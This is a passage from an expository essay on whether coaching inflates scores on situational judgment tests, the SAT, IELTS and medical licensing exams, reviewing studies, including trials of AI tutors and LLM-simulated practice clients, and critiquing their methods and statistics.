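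A candidate whose ratings correlate 0.5 with the panel's has some insight. If the panel's ratings have an SD of 1 and hers have an SD of 2, her mean penalty is 3. It would fall to 1 if she answered 4 throughout, and to 0.75 if she kept the same opinions but reduced the SD of her ratings to 0.5, though her insight would be the same in each case.

Medical schools have had the same problem with script concordance tests. Candidates read a short case and a possible diagnosis, then rate on a five-point scale from −2 to +2 how a new finding changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. Each answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. Suppose that on one item five experts choose +1, three choose +2 and two choose 0. Then +1 earns full credit, +2 earns 0.6, 0 earns 0.4, and the negative answers earn nothing. If half the items are like this one and the other half are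 the same with the signs reversed, a candidate who always answers 0 earns 0.4 per item. A candidate who always answers −2 or +2 has to get the direction right on two-thirds of the items to match that.

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed real answers and found that examinees could raise their scores drastically by never choosing the ends of the scale. An examinee who chose the midpoint for every item would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. They concluded they could not recommend this kind of scoring.

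One medical school changed its questions instead. *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing* reports that in the 2012 exam, replacing extreme answers would have raised the average for third-year students from 50.2 to 55.6 percent. From 2013 the examiners balanced the exam by including enough items whose best answer was an extreme one. After that, students averaged 57.4 percent, and the simulated strategy of replacing extreme answers averaged 46.7. Balancing works where experts agree that a finding nearly settles the diagnosis. Ethical dilemmas may offer fewer such items, since experts seldom all give an action in a dilemma the most extreme rating.

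For rating SJTs, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2011 to keep the questions and rescore the answers. The scorer subtracts each candidate's average rating from all her ratings, then divides by the SD of her ratings. The scorer does the same with the panel's averages. In the example, 7 and 1 become +1 and −1, and so do 5 and 3. The candidate who had the actions the wrong way round gets −1 and +1 with or without the tip. McDaniel and colleagues found that the adjustment often eliminated the gain from avoiding extremes. It also made individual questions better predictors and narrowed the average score gap between White and Black test takers, who tend to differ in how often they use the ends of a scale.

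Rescoring discards information about how lenient a person is, which is a drawback for a test with a pass mark. A candidate who rates the good action 7 and the bad one 4 gets +1 and −1 after rescoring, a perfect result, although she considers the bad action neutral. If the bad action is leaving a faulty alarm switched off until the end of a shift, the examiner needs to know that she sees it that way. A candidate who rates everything 4 has an SD of zero, so the scorer needs a separate rule for her. Rescoring also can't remove the effect of advice that changes which action a candidate prefers, such as "confront problems", and it can't be applied to written answers.

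Rescoring can also reveal inflation that the old scoring hid. De Leng and colleagues gave the same SJT scenarios twice to 317 applicants to a Dutch medical school, first at an orientation day and then three months later on the day of the selection tests. The applicants used more extreme ratings the second time, and their scores rose only when the scoring corrected for response style. They seem to have moved towards the favoured answers but lost the benefit under the old scoring by overstating them. A coach who told them to avoid the ends of the scale would have let them keep it. Some of the rise may come from having seen the scenarios before, and the applicants knew that the SJT would not count towards selection, so they were under less pressure than in a live exam.

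### When an AI system does the coaching

A human coach is expensive, and candidates usually get only a few hours. An AI coach can read every practice answer and reply immediately. In the trial closest to judgment testing, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) recruited 94 people with less than a year's counseling experience. Each held a ten-minute text conversation with a simulated client, a language model playing someone such as a veteran who wants to see his children again. They then practiced for 20 minutes with a second client and talked for ten minutes with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on each of their replies, with an explanation and a suggested alternative.

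The feedback group improved by 0.32 to 0.39 SD in asking questions and in reflecting back what the client had said. The group that practised without feedback improved in neither. It made fewer unsuitable suggestions, by 0.39 SD, but its empathy fell by 0.52 SD. Louie and colleagues attribute both changes to the simulated clients. The clients reacted sceptically to advice, so the trainees gave less of it. The clients also responded similarly to warm and cold replies, so the trainees had no reason to stay warm. People who rehearse ethical dilemmas with a chatbot could likewise learn whatever the chatbot rewards.

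At the end of the study, the groups differed in empathy by 0.72 SD. Much of that gap comes from the decline in the group without feedback, because the feedback group's improvement was 0.23 and could have been chance. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that either kind of practice is better than none. Each conversation also had a different client, which could account for some of the change over time.

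Automatic classifiers identified which replies showed empathy or good questions, and they agreed with human experts only moderately well. The classifiers and the feedback model were also trained on the same expert annotations, so trainees may have learned what those annotators liked and scored higher for it, whether or not a real client would feel better understood. A candidate who prepares for an AI-graded exam with a similar model is in the same position, since the coach and the grader may both favor qualities that have little to do with judgment.

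AI tutors for ordinary exams now do about as well as human ones over a single session. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions for the GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools. Participants took a pretest, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The AI groups gained 6.15 percentage points more than the video group, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27 (about 0.38 standard deviations of the gain). Human tutoring beat AI tutoring by 0.58 points, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under the study's criterion. The cheapest AI tutor cost under seven cents a session.

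For judgment tests, the price may matter more than the size of the gain, because coaching this cheap could reach every candidate. The experiment does not separate competence from test-specific skill, since the second test had the same format and covered the same concepts as the first. Expert reviewers who compared the AI tutors' lesson plans looked for test-taking strategy, among other things. No group practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain may come from practice that needs no tutor.

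People's performance while an AI is helping them is a poor measure of what they have learned. As Northcutt and colleagues summarise it, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted AI help improved high school students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their later results without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), however, found that scores on a knowledge test improved after people studied and wrote with AI.

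Trials in whole university courses also disagree. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a trial with 30 instructors at one US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported the opposite effect for tools that instructors designed for their own classes.

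Some of the designs in the second trial may help explain its result. In 19 classes, the tools asked questions and withheld the answer. One had students explain their reasoning in a short quiz before they could move on. Another helped them connect the evidence in a case to the ideas of the course without revealing the solution, which is close to what a good coach for an ethics essay would do. Students who have to produce the reasoning themselves get more practice at it than students who read a finished answer. But Liu and colleagues' tutor was also part of the course, so fitting a tool into a course does not guarantee a benefit, and no trial has yet compared tools that withhold answers with tools that give them for ethical judgment.

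### Stakes and later conduct

Volunteers in an experiment have less reason to try hard or learn tricks than candidates whose careers depend on the result. In the meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues, preparation raised scores by 0.30 SD on tests with serious consequences and by 0.16 SD on others, but the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that experiments blur the contrast because everyone in the coached group has to prepare, whatever the stakes. Outside an experiment, people prepare hard for tests that matter to them and very little for others. Real candidates in a control group could also buy a course, which would shrink the measured effect.

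The other gap is that none of these experiments tracked what coached people later did at work. Louie and colleagues measured empathy minutes after the practice ended, and Northcutt and colleagues gave their second test straight after the tutoring. Cullen and colleagues looked furthest ahead, to college grades.

Testing whether coaching weakens a test's correlation with later performance would take a large trial. Suppose a judgment test normally correlates 0.20 with later performance and a course lowers this to 0.10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need later performance records for about 1,500 coached and 1,500 uncoached people. They would also need an exam board willing to assign the coaching at random.

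## Coached and uncoached candidates in live admissions tests

Candidates in a live admissions test care about the result and decide for themselves whether to buy a course. Score differences between those who buy one and those who don't may therefore partly reflect differences that existed before the coaching. The longest argument over how to deal with this problem concerns the SAT. Companies that sell SAT courses have claimed large benefits, while the College Board, which owns the test, has claimed small ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how each side's studies chose their comparison groups.

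For most of the dispute, the SAT had a math section and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, puts the SD of each section at about 100 points, so 10 points is about 0.1 SD. In 1998, the coaching companies Kaplan and the Princeton Review both said that their students gained more than 100 points on average over the two sections (Education Week, 1998). That is about 50 points a section, or half an SD, from a course that cost around $800.

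### Why an average gain is not an effect

Coaching companies were advertising score gains, and Briggs told the reporter Zehr (2001) that "a gain is different from an effect". A gain includes any rise that would have happened without the course.

That ordinary rise is large on the SAT. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (Briggs, 2001) used a national survey that followed American students through high school. Those who took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and later the SAT improved by about 33 points in math and 27 in verbal. A coaching company that enrolled average students for a year could therefore truthfully advertise a 60-point gain even if its teaching had no effect.

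Luck adds to the problem. A student who has a bad day on the first attempt is likely to do better on the second, and a bad first result is also a reason to sign up for a course. *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect* (Domingue and Briggs, 2009) identified students whose PSAT scores fell well below what their earlier school tests predicted. With coaching held constant, these students scored roughly 25 points higher on the corresponding section of the SAT than otherwise similar students. A tutor who taught many of them would look very effective.

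### Nine students a group

Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor at Quinnipiac University who has no connection with the Kaplan company, taught an SAT math course over two summers. His students had 30 to 35 hours of instruction in four weeks, according to *Study*, a report by FairTest, an American group that campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests. Each summer, nine of his students had had no earlier coaching. They gained 60 points on average in the first summer and 87 in the second. Briggs (2002), in *Comment*, worked out how much of these gains the course could have caused.

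| SAT math points | First summer | Second summer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 60 | 87 |
| After subtracting the usual retake gain of 13 | 47 | 74 |
| After a further cut of 26 percent for self-selection | 35 | 55 |
| 95 percent interval | −5 to 75 | 15 to 95 |

Kaplan himself had made the first subtraction, of 13 points, which was the average gain of students nationwide who took the SAT twice. Fifty students at a local high school had gained the same amount. Briggs doubted that either group was a fair comparison. The national figure included students who had started as low as 280, while Kaplan's groups had started at 460 and 480 on average. Nobody knew how motivated the local students were or how else they had prepared.

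The 26 percent cut came from Briggs's national survey, where adjusting for family background and school record reduced the apparent math effect by that share. He called applying it here "pure speculation". The cut could easily be too small, since students who spend part of their summer on math with a professor may be more motivated than the typical student who buys a course.

The width of the interval depends on the size of the groups. Briggs assumed that the students' results had a standard deviation of about 60 points. The average of nine results then has a standard error of 60/√9, or 20 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors, or 40 points, each way. Narrowing it to 10 points each way would take about 140 students.

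Pooling the two summers into one group of 18 gives an effect of 45 points, with an interval of about 17 to 73. If Briggs's corrections are right, the course probably did some good. But the result is about as consistent with the College Board's range at the time, 15 to 30 points in math, as with an effect twice that size. Kaplan also argued that steady progress on five practice tests showed the course was working. Briggs replied that taking the tests could have produced that progress without the teaching.

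Kaplan kept teaching and collecting scores, and by 2005, FairTest's *Redux* reports, he had taught 34 previously uncoached students over six summers. They gained 78 points and a control group gained 15, so he put the effect at 63. Applying the same 26 percent cut and the same SD gives an estimate of about 47 points, with an interval of 26 to 67. Chance is no longer a good explanation for the effect, but self-selection could still explain at least part of it. Students with lower first scores gained more, which good teaching might cause, but so would regression to the mean.

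### Estimates from national samples

A larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias from self-selection. To reduce that bias, researchers have to compare coached students with uncoached students who resemble them. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a College Board survey of more than 4,000 people, a nationally representative sample of those who took the SAT in 1995–96. About 500 of them had attended coaching programs outside school. Powers and Rock adjusted for differences between the groups in several ways. Their estimates of coaching's effect varied somewhat, but all were far below the coaching companies' claims.

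Briggs, who had no ties to the test makers or the coaching companies, found much the same in his survey. The coached students came from wealthier families, studied longer outside school and more often had private tutors and parents who urged them to prepare. Among students with the same earlier PSAT score, those who took a commercial course scored 33 points higher over the two sections. Adjusting for family background and school record reduced the gap to 22 points, and also adjusting for motivation and other preparation reduced it to 21. Domingue and Briggs did a similar analysis of students who were in tenth grade in 2002, and adjustment reduced the gap between coached and uncoached students from 54 points to 17.

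| Study | Coached students | Math effect | Verbal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers and Rock | about 500 of over 4,000 | 13 to 18 points (0.13–0.18 SD) | 6 to 12 points (0.06–0.12 SD) |
| *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* | 573 of 3,492 | 14 to 15 points (0.14–0.15 SD) | 6 to 8 points (0.06–0.08 SD) |
| Domingue and Briggs | 357 of 1,552 | 11 to 15 points (0.11–0.15 SD) | 6 to 9 points (0.06–0.09 SD) |

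The agreement is reassuring, but all the studies can adjust only for what a survey records. If determined students both buy courses and improve faster, and the survey doesn't measure their determination, then even the 15-point estimate is too high. If struggling students buy courses out of worry, the estimate may be too low.

The effects of coaching also vary a lot around the averages. Domingue and Briggs sorted students by how likely they were to buy coaching, given their background. The estimated effect on math scores was −18 points among the least likely buyers and 72 points among the most likely. They suggest that affluent families, who are the most likely buyers, may pay for better courses. Unmeasured ambition could produce the same pattern, and the 72-point estimate is based on a comparison with rather few uncoached students.

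In 1983 DerSimonian and Laird pooled the published SAT studies and sorted them by design. Studies that compared coached students' gains with national norms gave effects four to five times larger than studies with matched or randomly assigned groups. The better-controlled studies gave about 10 points, or 0.1 SD, which DerSimonian and Laird considered too small to matter in practice. Four to five times that effect is 40 to 50 points a section, close to what the companies were advertising fifteen years later. The companies could therefore have reached their figures without inventing them, by leaving out the control group.

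Ten points may matter more than that verdict implies. Inside Higher Ed cites a 2009 study by an association of admission counselors in which more than a third of colleges thought a 30-point gain could "significantly improve" an applicant's chances. A combined effect of about 20 points is not far below that.

### The critics' case

Critics pointed out that the low estimates came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT for the College Board and employed several of the main researchers on coaching. In 1980 Slack and Porter accused ETS of ignoring three studies with large gains when it calculated average effects. Briggs replied that two of the three had no control group and studied only boys at private preparatory schools, while the third found a gain of 33 points in math, just above the College Board's range.

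A US government investigation gave the critics better evidence. In 1976 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, subpoenaed the enrollment records of three coaching companies around New York and matched them with SAT scores. Its staff compared 556 coached students with 1,566 uncoached ones. One company's course lasted 40 hours and another's lasted 24. The third company had too few students to analyse.

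The first FTC report estimated that the 40-hour course raised scores by as much as 55 points in verbal and 40 in math. The agency's head office objected that the coached and uncoached students differed in background, and a reanalysis that adjusted for this estimated a gain of 30 points on each section. The 24-hour course had small effects that could have been due to chance.

Donald Rock of ETS then asked whether the coached students had been improving faster all along. He looked at students who took the PSAT and then the SAT twice, and bought coaching only after the first SAT. Their verbal scores were already rising faster than the control group's before they had coaching. Allowing for this cut the verbal effect to 17 points in Briggs's account. Messick (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, gives about 11 for the model that allows for different growth rates. The math effect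 stayed at about 30 points.

Estimates of the verbal effect for the same students and the same course were 55, 30 and 17 points, depending on the analysis. Messick, who worked for ETS, described even the adjusted figures as a mixture of coaching and self-selection, because nobody had assigned the students at random. Still, one company's math effect of 0.3 SD held up in every reanalysis, while the other company's course had almost no effect. A national average of 15 points is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular course.

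According to FairTest, Kaplan thought the College Board accepted studies that suited it and explained away the rest, and he complained that the coaching companies had made no serious effort to back up their advertising. His charge of bias has some merit, but researchers outside the testing industry have not found gains near 100 points either. The blogger jefftk (2014), in *SAT Coaching*, summarises a 2010 analysis by Buchmann that estimated a combined effect, after adjustment, of 30 points for commercial classes and 37 for private tutors. Those estimates are higher than Briggs's but only about a third of what the companies claimed.

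### Free practice and recent data

The College Board later published the kind of figure it had criticised. In 2015 it partnered with Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, to provide free SAT practice. *Exam ready* (2025), a Brookings Institution review, reports that in 2017 the Board announced that six to eight hours of this practice was associated with a 90-point increase, and 20 hours with a 115-point increase. Neither figure allowed for the points students normally gain between the PSAT and the SAT.

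A 2020 follow-up compared students who had practised for at least six hours with students who had not used the program. Those who practised scored 21 points higher, or about 0.1 SD of the combined score, and the few who also followed one of the recommended study habits scored 39 points higher. The study did not randomly assign students, and the 10 percent who chose to practise for six hours or more were probably unusual in other ways.

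The maker of the ACT has both randomized and non-randomized results for its self-guided online course. In the non-randomized studies, users of the course gained about 1 point more than other students on the ACT's 36-point scale, equivalent to 20 to 30 SAT points. In a randomized trial, students with free access to the course did no better than students without it. More than half of the students with access never opened the program, and the rest used it for an average of 2.1 hours. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering the course, and provides little evidence about its effect on students who would have worked through it. Brookings found no rigorous study of expensive one-to-one SAT tutoring.

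The largest recent analysis, *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023), followed 120,384 students who took a version of the PSAT or SAT in each of grades 9 to 12. The College Board funded it. Few families would pay for coaching before the early PSATs, when little is at stake, so if paid coaching had a strong effect, scores should jump unusually between grades 10 and 12, mainly among wealthier students. Scores improved by similar amounts in the early and late periods. Only 3.4 percent of students from well-off families and 1.1 percent of students from poorer families improved by more than expected.

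This is good evidence against the idea that rich families routinely buy enormous gains, but it provides little information about small ones. The analysis did not use records of who had taken a course, and a boost of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in individual scores.

### Coaching for a judgment test

SAT research suggests that a typical commercial course raises scores by 0.1 to 0.2 SD in math and less in verbal. The best-known estimate from a live judgment test is much larger, at about 0.5 SD. It comes from *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012), which studied the situational judgment test in the Belgian entrance exam for medicine and dentistry.

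*The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education* (Buyse, 2011), a doctoral dissertation by one of the same researchers, analyzes the exam in detail. Candidates could sit it in July and, if they failed, again in August. After the 2008 and 2009 exams, about half of all candidates answered a questionnaire on how they had prepared. Buyse selected 894 who had failed in July, returned in August and had bought no SJT coaching before the first attempt. Of these, 218 paid for coaching between the two sittings.

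Buyse used propensity score matching to find a fair comparison for the 218. A statistical model estimated each candidate's probability of buying coaching from 46 variables, such as parents' education, the financial burden of university and use of free preparation. Suppose a candidate has well-educated parents, no money worries and a habit of discussing the SJT on web forums, and the model gives her a 60 percent chance of buying a course. If she bought one, her match is someone who had about the same chance but did not buy one. The two may differ in many details, but the measured characteristics should roughly balance across all the pairs.

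| Average SJT score | July | August | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 candidates who bought coaching | 11.11 | 16.20 | 5.09 |
| 218 matched candidates who did not | 12.11 | 14.77 | 2.66 |

The coached group gained 2.43 points more than the uncoached group, an effect of 0.50 SD (SD = 4.83). Excluding poorly matched pairs left 178 pairs and an effect of 0.53 SD. The uncoached candidates gained 0.55 SD through familiarity with the test, further study, better luck or perhaps an easier set of questions in August. A coaching company could have advertised the coached group's full gain of more than 1 SD, although about half of it would have come without the course.

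Matching on 46 variables may still miss differences in determination. Everyone in the sample had just failed an exam they needed to pass for a medical career, and had chosen to try again within weeks. Those who also paid for coaching were probably among the most determined. They may have worked harder at everything that summer, and any extra effort the questionnaire missed would be counted as an effect of coaching. Buyse acknowledges that the model has no direct measure of traits such as conscientiousness, but argues that the other preparation activities reflect them. That seems only partly right, since a questionnaire can record that two people did the practice exercises without showing how carefully each did them.

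The coached candidates had scored 0.21 SD below their matches in July, and Buyse's calculation assumes that without coaching they would have been just as far behind in August. If their low July scores were due entirely to bad luck, they would have caught up anyway, and the effect would be only their August lead of 0.30 SD. The true effect is probably between 0.30 and 0.50 SD.

The same method gives coaching effects of 0.45 SD on the science knowledge test and 0.34 SD on the reasoning test, two or three times the SAT estimates. Belgian courses may have been better than American ones, or the method may count as coaching effects some gains that came from the determination of people who failed and retook the exam. If it does, the 0.5 SD estimate for the SJT is also too high. But the SJT shows the largest effect of the three tests with or without the July scores, so the finding that it was the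 most coachable part of the exam seems more reliable than the exact figure. Stemig and colleagues, who later studied the same exam, concluded that commercial courses may help less than earlier work suggested.

### The Casper company's claim

Acuity Insights, which sells Casper, claims in *Are situational judgment tests like Casper vulnerable to coaching effects?* that coaching effects are "extremely small". It describes the research on situational judgment tests in general as showing an increase of "only 0.5 standard deviation". On the SAT that would be 50 points a section, a gain that ETS researchers found implausible when coaching companies claimed it.

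The company behind Casper asked 16,642 test takers how they had prepared and estimated how each method was associated with their scores. People who had taken a commercial course scored 0.10 lower than people who had not, with their other preparation held constant. The free methods were mostly associated with higher scores: 0.18 for reading the official advice, 0.17 for the full-length practice test, 0.17 for rehearsing answers with technology, 0.13 for studying likely questions and 0.12 for a shorter practice test. If these figures are in SDs, as they appear to be, a candidate who did all five would score 0.77 SD above one who did none of them.

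Acuity Insights reads this as reassurance about paid courses, but the analysis does not include an earlier score for each candidate. In the Belgian data, Buyse's matched comparison would have suggested that coaching lowered results on the reasoning test by 0.14 SD if it had left out the earlier July scores, whereas the estimate that included them was a gain of 0.34 SD. If weaker or more anxious applicants tend to buy Casper courses, a useful course could easily appear harmful.

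Holding other preparation constant can also understate the effect of a course. A decent course makes its students read the official advice and take the practice tests, and the company would attribute those gains to the free methods. The company also cannot treat the 0.77 as the benefit of free practice, because keen applicants do more of it and may score higher anyway.

The company also argues that Casper is harder to coach than other SJTs because candidates must write or speak their own answers. That may be true, but scores from a single sitting cannot show it. A better test would follow applicants who take Casper twice and compare the score gains of those who bought a course in between with the gains of those who didn't.

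## Following candidates into training and professional practice

If Casper's maker compared the retake gains of coached and uncoached applicants, it would learn how much a course raises scores, but not whether the coached applicants had become better at dealing with people. Finding that out requires later measures, such as grades in training, patients' complaints or disciplinary records. Researchers have used such measures to test whether coached candidates go on to perform better than similar uncoached ones, and whether scores still predict performance when many candidates have had coaching. The answers can differ, because unearned points that everyone gains do not change how well the scores predict performance.

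### Coached applicants at medical school

In July 2008, 1,085 first-time candidates for the Belgian medical entrance exam told Stemig and colleagues how they had prepared for its SJT. The free official help was a brochure with about ten practice questions and answers, and information sessions that universities ran to attract students. Some candidates also paid for websites or private tutors. The researchers compared the SJT scores of candidates who had used each method with the scores of those who hadn't. They later collected grades in communication and interpersonal skills courses for the 154 candidates whose medical schools required such courses.

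| Preparation | Share who used it | Gap in SJT score (SD) | Gap in later grades (SD) | Standard error of the grade gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information session | 41% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Sample questions in the brochure | 69% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Paid website | 18% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Private tutor | 8% | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Free websites | 36% | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Books | 20% | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
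| Help from friends or family | 40% | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.18 |

The gaps in SJT scores are unadjusted differences between users and non-users of each kind of preparation. Adjusting for school record and parents' education reduced the gap for information sessions to 0.46 and the gap for sample questions to 0.37, and hardly changed the negative result for tutors. Stemig and colleagues suspect that some tutors, who are unregulated, were not competent. Worried candidates may also have been more likely to hire tutors. The gaps in later grades are adjusted for the other kinds of preparation, school record, parents' education and the financial burden of university.

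Of the forms of coaching, only using the sample questions had a statistically significant link with later grades. Stemig and colleagues concluded that most coaching raised SJT scores without improving interpersonal skills. They doubted that ten practice questions had improved those skills either, and attributed the link with grades to conscientiousness. Candidates who ignore a free booklet before an exam that decides their career may also be careless about their coursework.

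Students who scored 1 SD higher on the situational judgment test (SJT) got grades about 0.2 SD higher. If the booklet had raised scores by 0.37 SD, and the whole gain had been real skill, its users' grades should have been about 0.07 SD higher (0.2 × 0.37). Their grades were actually 0.42 SD higher, almost six times as much, so booklet users must have differed from other students in other ways.

The same arithmetic undermines the broader conclusion that coaching did not transfer. If the information sessions had produced only real skill, their users' grades should have been about 0.09 SD higher, which is half the standard error of the estimate, so the study could not have distinguished complete transfer from none. Stemig and colleagues would have needed grades for almost 5,000 students to detect an effect that small reliably. Even if random error in the SJT hid half of its relationship with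 skill, they would have needed more than 1,000.

The grade gaps for information sessions and private tutors were also sizeable but narrowly missed statistical significance. Since 8 percent of the candidates had a tutor, the tutoring figure probably comes from about a dozen students and deserves little weight.

The SJT's predictive validity was 0.169. It fell to 0.160 when the researchers controlled for the two official preparation methods, and to 0.153 when they controlled for all seven kinds of preparation. If coaching had added points unrelated to skill, controlling for it should have made the scores predict grades better. They predicted grades very slightly worse, which suggests that the SJT partly measured willingness to prepare.

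Stemig and colleagues took this as evidence that coaching does not degrade the test. But with 154 students, the 95 percent interval around 0.169 runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. A correlation can also stay almost the same while scores become seriously inflated, as in the worked pass-mark example. Most of the candidates had used the official material, so there was no uncoached year to compare them with.

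Buyse cites a meta-analysis of 95 studies in which SJT scores had a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.35 when researchers tested people already in the job, but only 0.18 when they tested applicants and followed them. Applicants have more reason to prepare or fake their answers than employees who volunteer for a study, which could explain some of the gap, as could experience on the job. In a later meta-analysis, 114 of 118 studies tested existing employees, so most of the evidence that SJTs predict performance comes from people with little to gain from coaching.

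### Whether coached scores still predict performance

An Israeli experiment avoided self-selection by assigning the coaching at random. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998), in *The effect of coaching on the predictive validity of scholastic aptitude tests*, studied 366 students who were spending a year completing their high school qualifications. They needed good scores on the Psychometric Entrance Test, which resembles the SAT, to get into university. Three-quarters of them took a course of about 40 hours between two sittings of the test, and the rest took it after the second. Each lesson explained one type of question. For verbal analogies, the students learned to look for about ten kinds of relation between words.

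The coached group gained 24 points and the uncoached group gained 1, a coaching effect of 0.24 SD. The correlation between test scores and grades on the national school-leaving exams rose from 0.41 before the course to 0.47 after it in the coached group, and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the uncoached group. Coaching apparently made no difference to predictive validity, and Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar said this refuted the critics who claimed it did.

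The experiment was too small for such a firm conclusion. The researchers could not obtain exam grades for about a quarter of the students, which left only 207 coached and 67 uncoached students. They calculated that they had a 57 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the coached group's correlation.

The study also checked whether coached and uncoached students with the same test score got the same grades, which is a better test for inflation. When the scores came from before the course, they did. With scores from after the course, the published averages and correlations imply that coached students had grades about 1.4 points lower than uncoached students with equal scores, where the average grade was about 83. A wholly artificial gain would produce a gap of about that size, but the standard error was about 1.1 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The school-leaving exams were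 also a poor measure of what the course had taught, because students had taken some of them before it began, and even a course that greatly improved their reasoning could not have raised those grades.

Older studies have mixed results. In two studies of children who had never seen the type of test used, short practice sessions slightly improved the tests' correlation with teachers' ratings or school achievement, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had been holding some children back. A 1986 study compared 2,127 coached and 2,127 uncoached medical students and found that the coached students did not have more academic trouble than their admission scores predicted.

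The exception is a 1965 study of preparatory schools for American military academies and selective colleges. Students' scores rose by about 0.75 SD on average. Students from the schools with the largest gains later did worse in college than their scores had predicted.

Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, simulated what would happen if a growing share of students learned test-specific tricks. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar report that, in the simulation, coaching could explain at most a tenth of the SAT's 8 percent decline in predictive validity between 1976 and 1985, or a drop of less than 1 percent.

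### Coached English scores and university marks

Researchers can detect inflation more directly by giving candidates a second test that their course did not cover. Hu and Trenkic (2019), in *The effects of coaching and repeated test-taking on Chinese candidates' IELTS scores*, did this with 153 Chinese master's students at a British university. All had taken IELTS, an English test scored from 1 to 9, and 87 had attended a preparation course for it. Soon after the students arrived, the researchers gave them the Duolingo English Test and a test in which they filled in the missing halves of words.

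Coached students averaged 6.66 on IELTS and uncoached students 6.81, a small difference. The gaps on the other two tests were 0.37 and 0.55 SD. Among students with the same IELTS score, those who had attended a course scored about 0.4 SD lower on the other two tests combined, equivalent to between a quarter and a third of an IELTS band.

Part of that gap may not come from coaching. Every IELTS score includes some luck, and if weaker speakers are more likely to buy a course, more of those who reach 6.5 will have been lucky. They would then do worse on a second test even if the course had no effect. But in *Teaching to the test* (Trenkic and Hu, 2021), a Shanghai study by the same researchers, 45 students on an intensive course gained about half a band in four weeks, yet did no better than 44 comparison students on an Oxford placement test, a vocabulary task or a test of sentence comprehension.

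IELTS still predicted marks at the British university. Each extra band was associated with 8.9 more points out of 100 on courses that depended heavily on language, and 3.7 more on other courses. Hu and Trenkic infer that score inflation was too small to stop the test from predicting marks. They add that it affected almost all the students, which left their ranking largely intact. Only 11 of the 153 had neither taken a preparation course nor repeated the test.

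A university that requires an IELTS score of 6.5 wants to know whether a student can follow lectures. If coaching inflates a student's score by 0.28 of a band, her marks on a language-heavy course should be about 2.5 points lower than those of an uncoached student with the same score. Hu and Trenkic did not compare the marks of coached and uncoached students, and a comparison among their 153 students could have missed a gap of that size.

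### Courses for medical licensing exams

A doctor who fails a licensing exam cannot practise, so companies find plenty of customers for preparation courses. There is little published evidence that the courses work. In 2004, McGaghie, Downing and Kubilius reviewed the research on commercial courses for medical exams, and Hao and colleagues cite their review as an example of weak or even negative effects.

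WebPath's *Study and Learning*, a guide from the University of Utah, describes one study of Step 1, the first part of the US medical licensing exam. Students who took a commercial course with coaching scored no better than those who studied alone. The course did not improve the scores of either stronger or weaker students once their scores on an earlier practice exam were taken into account. In Zhang, Rauchwarger and colleagues (2004), *Student USMLE Step 1 preparation and performance*, students who took courses scored lower. Students with weaker grades were the ones signing up, and according to *A Literature Review on Optimizing Study Strategies in Medical Education*, the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for second-year grades.

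The largest of these studies, *Review courses for the American Board of Surgery certifying examination* (2015), concerned an oral test of surgical judgment in which examiners ask how the candidate would handle a series of cases. It surveyed candidates just before they received their results, and 78 percent had taken a review course.

| Candidates | Pass rate with a course | Pass rate without | Approximate 95 percent interval for the difference |
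|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt (974) | 83.7% | 80.7% | −3 to 9 points |
| Repeat attempt (272) | 77.8% | 69.0% | −6 to 24 points |

The study found no evidence of a benefit and advised surgeons to bear that in mind when they prepare. But the 8.8-point difference for repeat candidates corresponds to a gain of about 0.27 SD, almost exactly the average effect that Hao and colleagues found in experiments. It was not statistically significant because only about 40 of the repeat candidates had not taken a course. Among first-time candidates, the difference corresponds to about 0.12 SD, and the interval includes a gain of 0.26 SD. These results are compatible with courses having no effect or a typical one. A course could also help surgeons answer examiners fluently without changing how they operate, and pass rates would not reveal that.

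### Licensing scores and later complaints

Canada has unusually good data on what licensing scores predict. In the 1990s it began requiring new doctors to pass a clinical exam with 20 short cases. In each case the candidate examined or talked to an actor playing a patient, and a trained doctor marked the candidate's performance. In three or four cases the doctor also marked communication, for example when a patient refused treatment for a terminal illness. Candidates lost marks for being condescending or judgmental, or for ignoring what the patient said.

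Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against these doctors, 17 percent of whom had at least one. The researchers also had the doctors' scores on an earlier written exam.

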